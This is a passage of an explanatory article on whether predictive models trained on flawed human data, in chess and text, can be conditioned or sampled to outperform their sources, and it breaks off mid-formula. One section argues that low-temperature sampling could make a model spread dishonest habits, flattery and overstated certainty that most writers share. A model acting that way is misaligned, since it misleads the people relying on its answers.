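# Can a predictor of flawed humans be conditioned to act better than its sources?

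## What would it mean for a predictor to act better than its sources?

A predictor is a model trained to give the probability of the next move, action or word in recorded data. Large language models begin as predictors of text, most of it written by people, and researchers have trained similar models on records of chess games and of people steering robots. The predictor's sources are the people and systems whose behaviour the data record. These sources make mistakes, as when chess players blunder or writers repeat myths on web pages. A model that predicts these records well also predicts the mistakes, and a program that samples its actions from those predictions makes the same kinds of mistakes.

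Conditioning is one proposed way around this. Engineers attach a signal of quality to the data, such as a player's rating or a "good" label. When they use the model, they have it predict what would come next given a high value of that signal. They hope the model will then act like the better part of its data, or perhaps better than anything in it.

### Prediction, imitation and the mixture of sources

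A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average penalty, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of writers finish a sentence with the truth and 30% with a myth, the model scores best by predicting 70% and 30%. A model that put all its probability on the truth would receive an infinite penalty the first time the myth appeared.

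In robotics and games, the same procedure is called behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how it usually works. A computer records an expert, often a person with a joystick, performing the task. Researchers split the recording into pairs of situation and action. They then train a model on those pairs, without using any reward, to approximate the expert's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation.

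What this implies for performance is a short piece of algebra, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out. Suppose $k$ sources respond to a situation $x$ with probabilities $f_i(y \mid x)$, and each recorded response comes from a source picked at random. With unlimited data and no limit on what it can fit, the predictor learns the plain average

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

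If each response has a reward, the predictor's expected reward is the average of its sources' expected rewards, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so an ideal predictor that samples from what it has learned cannot have a higher expected reward than its best source.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a result consistent with the algebra in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. When they sampled answers from the model's unaltered probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that fraction. Sampling at low temperature, which favours the most likely answers, gives different results.

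The algebra assumes that every source has equal weight, meaning that each is equally likely to be the one responding, whatever the situation. Conditioning works by changing the weights, and Zhang and colleagues note that unequal weights might let a predictor outperform its best source.

### Three bars

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists it as a common point of confusion how an agent trained only to mimic an expert could ever match or outperform that expert. Some of the confusion is about what "outperform" means when there are many experts. Write $r_i(x)$ for the expected reward of source $i$ on task $x$. A predictor can then try to clear

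- the average bar, $\mathbb{E}_x\big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i(x)\big]$: it does better than the average source;
- the best-source bar, $\max_i \mathbb{E}_x[r_i(x)]$: it does better overall than the single source with the highest overall score;
- the task-by-task bar, $\mathbb{E}_x[\max_i r_i(x)]$: it does better than a team that hands every task to whichever source is best at it.

Each bar is at least as high as the one before it. Zhang and colleagues call clearing the best-source bar "transcendence". The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, defines all three bars in terms of error. He also adds a comparison with the average of all the humans' answers, which can be better or worse than the best individual's answers.

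The gap between the bars can be wide. Suppose a hydrologist and an entomologist are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's, and a test draws equally from both fields. The average source and the best source both score 60%, while the team scores 90%. If hydrologists write only about water and entomologists only about insects, a plain predictor answers each question the way its usual author would and also scores 90%. That is 30 points above the best source, though none of its answers is better than a specialist's. This result depends on people writing about what they know, as Cunningham points out. If both had written equally often about both fields, the predictor would have blended their answers and scored 60%.

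To meet the task-by-task standard, a predictor must do better on at least one task than every source does on it. Sometimes it can do this just by giving the right answer more often than the sources do. It might also find an answer that no source could have given, and Cunningham's algebraic example shows that this is possible in principle. Two people both know the sum of three unknown quantities, $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$. One also knows $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, and can subtract to find $w_2$. The other also knows $w_1 + w_2 - w_3$, and can find $w_3$ the same way. Neither can work out $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$, but a model trained on what both wrote down can.

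On some tasks, a model cannot do better than the best of its sources. A sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than the average reader but hardly more correct than every reader. A test whose answer key comes from human judgments cannot show that a model's judgment is better.

### Competence and conduct

The bars don't specify what the reward measures. In chess it measures playing strength, which is a kind of competence, meaning the ability to get the result the task calls for. With language models people also care about conduct, such as whether the model is honest about what it has grounds to believe and takes care not to harm the person relying on it. Someone can have either competence or good conduct without the other, as a skilled fraudster and a well-meaning amateur do.

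A signal of quality may track competence but not conduct, or the reverse. A chess rating, for example, carries no information about a player's honesty, and readers may approve of an essay because it is accurate, because it is charming, or because it agrees with them. A model that outputs a falsehood because nothing in its training pointed to the truth lacks competence. If the truth is recoverable from the model but the output contradicts it, the failure looks more like one of conduct. Both failures lower an accuracy score, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself show that a model has become more honest.

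The task-by-task standard is also demanding for conduct, because meeting it requires a model to be more honest in at least some situations than any of its sources would have been.

### Conditioning as Bayes' rule

For an ideal predictor, the effect of a label follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{action} \mid \text{situation, label}) \;\propto\; p(\text{label} \mid \text{situation, action})\; p(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}).$$

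The last factor is how often the sources take the action in that situation. The factor before it is how often the label accompanies the action when they do. Conditioning reweights what the sources already do. An action becomes more probable if the label accompanies it more often than it accompanies the alternatives. An action that no source ever takes has zero probability under any label.

Suppose that 10% of authors are careful and answer correctly 90% of the time, while the other 90% are careless and answer correctly half the time. A randomly chosen answer is right with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54$. Someone then labels 80% of the careful authors "careful" and mistakenly gives the same label to 20% of the careless ones. Labelled authors make up $0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26$ of the total, and $0.08 / 0.26$ of them, or about 31%, really are careful. A predictor conditioned on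 the label is right with probability $0.31 \times 0.9 + 0.69 \times 0.5$, or about 62%. Calculating from answers instead of authors gives the same figure. The label appears on 30% of right answers and about 21% of wrong ones, so it is weak evidence and raises the probability of a right answer only from 54% to 62%.

A perfect label would give 90% accuracy. With an imperfect label, accuracy is $0.5 + 0.4q$, where $q$ is the share of authors labelled careful who really are. When careful authors are rare, mislabelling careless ones matters more than missing careful ones, because even a modest error rate among the many careless authors puts a lot of them in the labelled group. Finding every careful author, while still mislabelling 20% of the careless, raises accuracy only to 64%. Cutting the mislabelled share from 20% to 5%, without finding any more of the careful authors, raises it to 76%.

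Conditioning on a label for authors cannot take this predictor past 90%. Such a label gives information about who is writing but not about the particular answer, so the conditioned predictor is still a mixture of authors, and the argument about averages still applies. A label on individual answers can raise accuracy further. If a grader marks 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones as good, conditioning on that mark gives $0.513 / (0.513 + 0.023)$, or about 96%, which is more than any author achieves. But the predictor must then work out which answer the grader would mark as good on each new question, which is close to knowing the right answer.

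Filtering means removing the unlabelled data before training. In the ideal case it gives the same result as conditioning, since a predictor trained only on the labelled authors would also be right 62% of the time. In practice the methods differ, because a conditioned model can still learn grammar and facts from the text that a filter would discard, and its user can ask for different values of the label. Changing how one samples from the predictions adds no information about quality. Reinforcement learning does add new information. The model tries actions, receives feedback on the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned reward, so it can learn behaviour that appears in no record.

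### The ceiling and Sutskever's reply

Many researchers regard human data as a ceiling on performance. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that imitating a flawed expert reproduces the flaws, and that an imitator has no way to improve on the expert without a true reward or some other correcting signal. A quality label might count as such a signal, so conditioning on one could still let a predictor act better than its sources.

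David Silver, a leading researcher on the Go program AlphaGo, said in April 2025 that language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). He thinks going beyond that knowledge would take a different type of method, in which AI systems discover things for themselves. He has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this.

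Kahn extends the point to human ratings. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to the expert commentators, but it later proved to be a key to the win. Human raters would probably have marked it down. If so, labels that record human opinion can steer a model away from behaviour that would beat humans. The objection is weaker against labels that record outcomes, because the win would have counted in the move's favour.

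In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that one can ask a capable enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, he said, but the network may well be able to extrapolate how one would behave.

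Patel asked where the insight would come from, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. To predict text well, a model has to capture what produced it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote it. A model that has learned how these characteristics shape behaviour could guess how someone would behave if they had a combination of them that nobody has. Sutskever expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

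Sutskever's request names a condition that no source meets, so the algebra of mixtures, which covers a predictor that reproduces its sources, does not refute his argument. Bayes' rule cannot settle the matter either, because there are no examples of the condition to reweight. The output therefore depends on how the trained network generalises. Sutskever offered a reason to think it could generalise well, but no experiment. In a November 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel devoted a whole segment to why humans are better than models at generalising, the ability on which the 2023 argument depends. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever also said the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow.

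### Why a predictor can hold more skill than it shows

Sutskever's first step, that prediction demands an understanding of causes, has considerable support. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorise, which is far harder. Prediction is similarly harder than writing for the results section of a scientific paper, where the author could report what the experiment showed, and for any text that a person revised for days and a model must predict in one pass.

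*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws behind it. A model that had to predict Brahe's next entry would score better if it captured those laws, so training would favour an understanding that Brahe lacked.

A predictor of many authors also needs more breadth than any one of them. Unlike them, it must anticipate what a chemist, a poet and a conspiracy theorist would each write, and infer from a few lines which of them is writing.

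These arguments establish what training rewards, not what it produces. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to what a real network of limited size will learn. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to rebut the claim that imitating human text cannot make a model more capable than the people who wrote it. The objection still matters for anyone who hopes to use the extra skill. *If Anyone Builds It* itself mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

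Measurements show that language models predict text better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text, for a total of 18,530 guesses. The participants were right 29% of the time on average, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. Part of the models' advantage may come from the odd way they split words, since the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have stored more general knowledge than a person has, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

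At the time, people still generally did better than these same models at answering questions and writing code, even though the models were superhuman at prediction. Some of that gap should be expected even of a very capable predictor. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing someone she knows well. She guesses which errors that person would make and performs them, but guessing correctly does not make her equally prone to error.

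We can quantify this with the careful and careless authors. Imagine a predictor that can always tell which of two possible answers is right. On unlabelled text, its best prediction still assigns the right answer a probability of only 54%, because that is how often the authors give it, so plain sampling will produce the wrong answer 46% of the time. Knowing the right answer also reduces its training loss on this text by only about 0.005 bits per question, compared with guessing 50–50. When the context makes clear that the author is careful, the same knowledge reduces the loss by about 0.53 bits. A predictor therefore has most to gain from learning the truth when authors are recognisably careful, and its output is most likely to reveal the truth in those contexts.

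The wording of a prompt can condition a model the way a label does. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned, from many recorded observations, a pattern in the sky that no astronomer has noticed. If the prompt is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as a person would, with the same error. But if the prompt is the start of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model should continue with the true position, because the planet's actual position determined what came next in the data.

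## Can a predictor beat its sources without any signal of quality?

A predictor without quality labels can already do surprisingly well, so the benefit of conditioning is only the improvement over that baseline. How well the baseline does depends on how a program picks actions from the predictor's probabilities, and on whether the predictor's sources tend to make the same mistakes.

The averaging argument of Zhang and colleagues rules out transcendence, meaning a higher expected reward than the best single source, only if three assumptions hold. The predictor must sample at exactly the learned frequencies, every source must be equally likely to be responding whatever the situation, and the data must cover the test situations. When one of these fails, a predictor can sometimes outperform its best source.

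### Low temperature as a vote

The assumption about sampling is the easiest to drop. At temperature $\tau$, a program usually chooses action $y$ in situation $x$ with probability

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the program picks each action at its learned frequency. Lower values exaggerate the differences between these frequencies, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely action.

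Suppose that 40% of the recorded answers to a question are right and three wrong answers get 20% each. A predictor that samples answers in these proportions is right 40% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that to 57%, lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 84%, and always picking the most likely answer raises it to 100%. If all the questions are like this one, a predictor can score 100% after learning only from sources who score 40%.

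Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote among the sources, although the winning answer needs only the most support, not more than half. The program also pools the sources' probabilities rather than counting each source's favourite. For example, one player might make a certain blunder 60% of the time and the best move 40% of the time, while another does the same with a different blunder. Each player's favourite move is a blunder, but in their pooled games the best move leads with 40%, against 30% for each blunder.

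Low-temperature sampling beats the best source if and only if always picking the most likely action does. As the temperature falls, the sampled distribution converges to the most likely action, so its expected reward converges to that action's reward. If that reward is strictly higher than the best source's, the expected reward is also higher than the best source's at all sufficiently low temperatures.

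Zhang and colleagues then prove that the condition holds for two idealised kinds of data. In the first, a single source acts optimally but sometimes picks an action at random. Even a player who moves at random 90% of the time, in a position with 20 legal moves and one best move, plays the best move 14.5% of the time and each of the others 4.5% of the time. In the second, several specialists are perfect in their own fields and guess at random elsewhere. Their guesses spread evenly over all the answers, so one specialist who knows the right answer is enough to make it the most common.

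In May 2025, more than 143,000 people voting on each move drew an online chess game with Magnus Carlsen, according to AP's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw*. Chess.com, which hosted the game, had predicted a clear win for Carlsen. The draw is weak evidence for voting alone, because the players could also discuss each move, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. Garry Kasparov and Viswanathan Anand both won their earlier games against "the world", as KIRO 7 noted.

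### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with ChessFormer, a set of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 50 million parameters each. They took games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. The models read each game as a string of characters giving the moves and the result, with no ratings, rules or picture of the board. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose strength they had first measured on Lichess. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

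At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. For the first model, that is about 500 points above the best players in its data, a lead that corresponds to a score of about 95% under the usual Elo formula. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues put the first model nearer 1450. The third model did not surpass the 1500 cap on its own data.

To see where the improvement came from, they analysed 100 games that the first model played against Stockfish's lowest level. For each position, they used Stockfish to compare the quality of the model's move with that of 100 moves sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities.

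| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Stockfish's best move | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain in winning chances is only about two percentage points per position, with small changes in many positions and gains of more than five points in some. This fits how weak players lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is likely to be the most common move. Even at the lowest temperature, though, the model found Stockfish's best move less than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues say their experiment shows a model removing errors, and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

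A literal vote also requires many records of the same position, which chess provides only near the start and end of a game. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so the model must in effect pool the choices players made in similar positions. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal states, positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together, which suggests that the network does some of this pooling.

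Maia, an earlier set of chess models that imitate human players, showed a similar effect. Each model was trained on players near a single rating, and every model played above that level. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 model to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. If a model that takes a rating as input plays above that rating, the excess may come entirely from how it picks its moves, so a fair test of the rating's effect would hold the temperature fixed.

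### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They measured diversity as the entropy of players' moves in a position, divided by its maximum, so 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means all legal moves are equally common. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, average entropy fell as the rating cap rose.

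This evidence comes from only three datasets, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where few positions recur. Zhang and colleagues had more control in a simulation, where five sources labelled data using noisy versions of a correct rule. A model trained on those labels beat the best source when the sources differed a lot and the temperature was low.

A later match makes it less likely that the two chess models, trained on quite different data, both ended up near 1500 because a network of this size cannot play much better without seeing the board. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, pitted a new chess model against several public ones, restricting both sides to legal moves and having them always play the likeliest. In 200 games, it beat the third ChessFormer by 363 Elo points. It beat Chess-GPT, another model that has about 50 million parameters and reads games character by character,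 by only 166. A network of that size and format can therefore play roughly 200 points better than the third ChessFormer. The two may have differed in other aspects of their training, so the match does not establish that diversity was the reason.

### When most sources make the same mistake

In a variation of the earlier example, 40% of answers are still right, but the other 60% all repeat one misconception. Faithful sampling is right 40% of the time, as before, but lowering the temperature now reduces accuracy, to 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and 16% at 0.25. Always picking the most likely answer gives the misconception every time.

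The sources are equally accurate in both examples, so their accuracy does not determine whether a vote helps. On a test that mixes the two kinds of question, every source scores 40%, while the vote's score equals the share of questions whose wrong answers are scattered. The vote does much better than every source if that share is 90%, and much worse if it is 10%.

*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an informal post about this argument, compares a language model to the crowd that guessed the weight of an ox for Francis Galton in 1906. The median of the 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The post concludes that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd, which can be higher than that of any member. One commenter objected that this works only to the extent that errors in human reasoning are noise rather than bias, and saw no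 reason why most of the error couldn't be bias. In the second example, all of the error is bias.

The same arithmetic applies to honesty. Lies that people invent for their own purposes differ from person to person, so a vote tends to remove them, but dishonest habits that most people share become universal. Suppose that 30% of reviewers who abandoned a book admit it and 70% write as though they had finished. A program that picks the most likely review will then always produce one that implies the book was finished, so its reviews will be less honest than the average reviewer's. Flattery and overstated certainty would also become universal wherever they are the norm. Lowering the temperature might also correct names and dates that individual reviewers got wrong, so the same setting can make a model more accurate and less honest. Zhang and colleagues did not measure honesty, so this conclusion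 rests only on the arithmetic.

Language adds a complication that chess lacks, because a program that picks the most likely text compares wordings rather than meanings. If 60% of writers state a truth in three equally common ways and 40% repeat a myth as a fixed phrase, the myth is the most likely sentence, at 40% against 20% for each wording of the truth, even though most writers state the truth. Low temperatures still often help in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that low temperatures improved the scores of several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. That experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it shows that removing noise helps but does not show transcendence.

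### How much correlation costs

Theory from 2026 quantifies the damage from shared errors. *Odds Law* (2026) considers a committee voting between right and wrong, where some shared circumstance $S$, such as common training or a common blind spot, affects every member. If each member is right with probability $p(S)$ given that circumstance, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{majority wrong}) = P\big(p(S) < \tfrac12\big).$$

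Adding voters cures every error except those where the circumstance leaves the typical member more likely wrong than right. Even when the shared circumstance never pushes the committee below one half, correlation reduces the value of extra members. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between votes, $n$ voters give a vote share about as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

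independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Tests that treat language models as voters show how large the problem can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true when the vote is compared with the best model. But the models averaged only about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so it would have been a good choice for someone who could not tell which model was best.

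Models may also agree more on their errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both had answered wrongly and found that more accurate models were more likely to have given the same wrong answer. Similarly, stronger players in the chess data varied less in their moves. In both cases, the errors that are easiest to remove seem to disappear first.

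By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among 12 candidate solutions from a single strong model, and this beat every other practical selection method on every benchmark with room for improvement. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it did as well as a selector that already knew the answers. The paper attributes the benefit to differences between the models' errors. The format of the questions may explain some of the contrast with Colombian law. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely agree. Wrong answers coincide more easily on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options, usually written to be tempting.

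### Learning from whoever knows

A vote doesn't help when most people share a misconception, but a predictor may still do well if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, one of three routes to transcendence they describe. The others are skill denoising, which is the vote, and skill generalization, where a model combines facts that no single source knew all of.

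They tested each route with their simulated experts. To create the facts, they took a network of real ones from Wikidata, an online database, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the names with fictional ones so that a model's earlier training couldn't help it. The resulting network had about 25,000 entities linked by 54,500 facts, such as who governs a place or who wrote a film.

In the denoising setting, the experts made random, independent errors. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always picked the most likely answer got more than 80% right. Four out of five statements about a typical fact were false, but the false ones were scattered over many possible names, so the correct name was usually still the most common.

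For selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different levels of knowledge in them. If an expert was right about a share $s$ of an area, it wrote down a given fact from that area with probability

$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, someone who knows 10% of an area writes down only 10% of the facts they come to. At $\alpha = 0.8$, they write down 28%, and most of what they write is wrong. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the whole network, but with enough experts the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it rose with $\alpha$. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions. But as they describe the experiment, each expert's errors were again random replacements, so a vote could have removed many of them too. The experiment therefore does not show how well selection works when the uninformed all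 believe the same thing.

Their theory gives a condition for the case of two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be their expected rewards on question $x$, and let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be the probabilities that each is the author of a recorded answer to it. For a faithful sampler to beat both,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0.$$

For the sampler to beat both experts, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. The sampler's reward on a question is $g_a r_a + g_b r_b$, so beating $a$ requires $\mathbb{E}[g_b(r_b - r_a)] > 0$ and beating $b$ requires $\mathbb{E}[g_a(r_a - r_b)] > 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

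The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive when one of its terms is negative. If $a$ is right 90% of the time on every question, $b$ is right 50% of the time, and $a$ writes 80% of the answers, the left-hand side is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. The sampler is then right 82% of the time, which is worse than $a$ alone, because $b$ is never the better expert. The sampler can beat its sources when they are the hydrologist and entomologist from the earlier example, who are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. If the specialist writes a share $g$ of the answers in each field, the sampler scores $30 + 60g$ per cent, which exceeds the 60% each expert scores alone when $g$ is greater than one half.

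### Combining what different sources know

In the generalization experiment, each test question required two facts, each known to a different expert. For example, a question might ask which award a film's screenwriter won, when one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew about the award. The experts made no errors, so voting could not correct anything. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer.

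The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the cross-expert questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Phrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate name first raised it to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down this name turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

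They also offer a reason why a network might learn to combine facts. Memorising the two-step questions takes one entry per question, while combining takes one entry per single fact plus some fixed cost. A learner biased toward simple solutions should therefore combine facts once the questions outnumber the facts by more than that fixed cost. The experiment had 80,000 questions and about 54,500 facts, so combining was already the simpler solution unless the fixed cost was large. The model still failed on most cross-expert questions, which suggests that a bias toward simplicity only partly describes how such networks learn. The taxonomy leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would acquire an ability that its sources' knowledge does not contain even in pieces.

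### Passing a teacher for a while

These arguments all concern a predictor that has finished learning its sources' behaviour. A model that is still training can outperform its source for a different reason. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model acts for itself and learns to match a teacher's probabilities in the situations it reaches. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, students became more successful than their teachers, then got worse as training continued.

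The paper explains this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time and so succeeds on 69% of attempts. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, for a success rate of 9.9%. If imitation improves the weak decision faster than it worsens the strong one, the student's success rate climbs to 82% before settling at the teacher's 69%. The student's loss falls throughout, so the loss alone would not reveal the decline from 82%. The student temporarily beats the teacher because it started out better at one of the decisions, and it loses that advantage once it imitates the teacher exactly.

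## Do game models play as well as the rating they are given?

Rated games are an unusually clean test of conditioning. Each recorded game includes a rating of each player's skill, estimated from that player's earlier results. Engineers can condition a model on a particular rating, have it play, and check whether its results match that rating. This is much harder with text, because few pages come with a measure of their quality and scoring an answer often takes an expert.

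The Elo formula links ratings to results. Counting a draw as half a win, a player rated $R$ should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}}$$

per game against an opponent rated $R'$. Read in the other direction, the formula turns a score into a performance rating. Someone who scores 50% against opponents rated 2500 has performed at 2500, and someone who scores 11% has performed at about 2140.

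A rating describes a player rather than a single move, so if the argument about labelled authors carries over, an ideal predictor that samples faithfully at a rating of 2500 will play like a typical 2500-rated player. It can play better only by choosing its moves in some other way. Real networks may play below the rating they are given.

### Ways of supplying a rating

The simplest way to imitate players of a chosen rating is to train a separate model for each band of ratings. Maia, a chess model, consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point step from 1100 to 1900. Users pick the network nearest to the rating they want, but they can't choose a rating above 1900.

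A single network can instead take the rating as an input. One could add a separate token for every rating, but few games would carry any given token, and nothing would tell the network that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, avoided both problems in their chess model, Allie. (The lead author, Yiming Zhang, is not the Edwin Zhang who led the ChessFormer study.) Allie learns two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the network can read. One stands for a "weak" player rated 500 and the other for a "strong" player rated 3000. For a player rated $k$, the input is a blend of the two:

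$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000 - k}{2500}.$$

A rating of 1500 is entered as a mix of 60% weak and 40% strong, and a rating of 2500 as 20% weak and 80% strong. Each game begins with two of these inputs, one for each player.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a newer model that uses the same idea but puts the two ends at 0 and 5000, so that every human rating falls well inside the range. The formula can also produce an input for a rating that no player has. The input changes linearly with the rating, but the network's output need not, and its response to an unfamiliar input depends on how it generalises.

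### Allie against 2,412 people

Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes in total. They removed some games at the more common ratings so that each 100-point range had roughly the same number. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, an estimate of how long a person would think, and a prediction of who will win.

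Five systems then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The plain version of Allie set its rating input to match the opponent and sampled moves at a temperature of 1. Another version kept its input at 2500 and always played the most likely move. Two more added a search through possible continuations, one with a fixed amount of search per move and one with an adaptive amount. The fifth system was Maia, using the network nearest to the opponent's rating.

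| System | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average gap from opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, sampling | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, likeliest move at 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

The rating input works over much of its range. The sampling version was roughly even with opponents rated up to about 2100 but fell behind stronger ones. It scored only 11.1% against players rated over 2400, and with its input set to 2500 it performed at 2136. If it played at close to 2100 when set to 2100, raising the input by another 400 points added only a few dozen points of strength.

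Scarce data is an unlikely explanation, since the training set had been balanced across ratings. Nor is sampling noise in the choice of moves the whole story. Always playing the likeliest move raised performance against 2500-rated players by 124 points, to 2260, which still left the model about 240 points short and losing 75% of its games against players above 2400. (The same version's 1799 against 1100-rated players says little about its strength. It won nearly all of those games, and a performance rating is not informative when one side almost always wins.)

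The shortfall looks worse next to Maia's result. The Maia network nearest to a 2500-rated opponent was trained on players rated 1900, and it performed at 2138. Allie was no stronger with its input set to 2500. Maia may have exceeded 1900 because individual players' mistakes average out.

The ratings are approximate. If the games were spread evenly, each system played fewer than 200 in each 200-point band of opponents, and Badanin puts the uncertainty of an Elo estimate at about ±50 points for 200 games. The difference between 2136 and 2138 is well within that uncertainty, but a shortfall of more than 350 points is far too large to be chance.

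### What search added

The adaptive version performed at 2528 against 2500-rated players, so it played as well as the rating requested. It averaged about 50 simulated continuations per move, with more where the network predicted that a person would think longer. The fixed version used 50 for every move and reached only 2318.

The search evaluated positions using the network's own prediction of who would win, which was learned entirely from the results of human games. Human records therefore contained enough information for play at 2500, though choosing moves from the network's move probabilities alone did not reach that level.

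Zhang and colleagues describe an idealised version of the search as a trade-off. Let $p(a)$ be the network's human-like probability for move $a$ and $Q(a)$ the result that the search expects after it. The search looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

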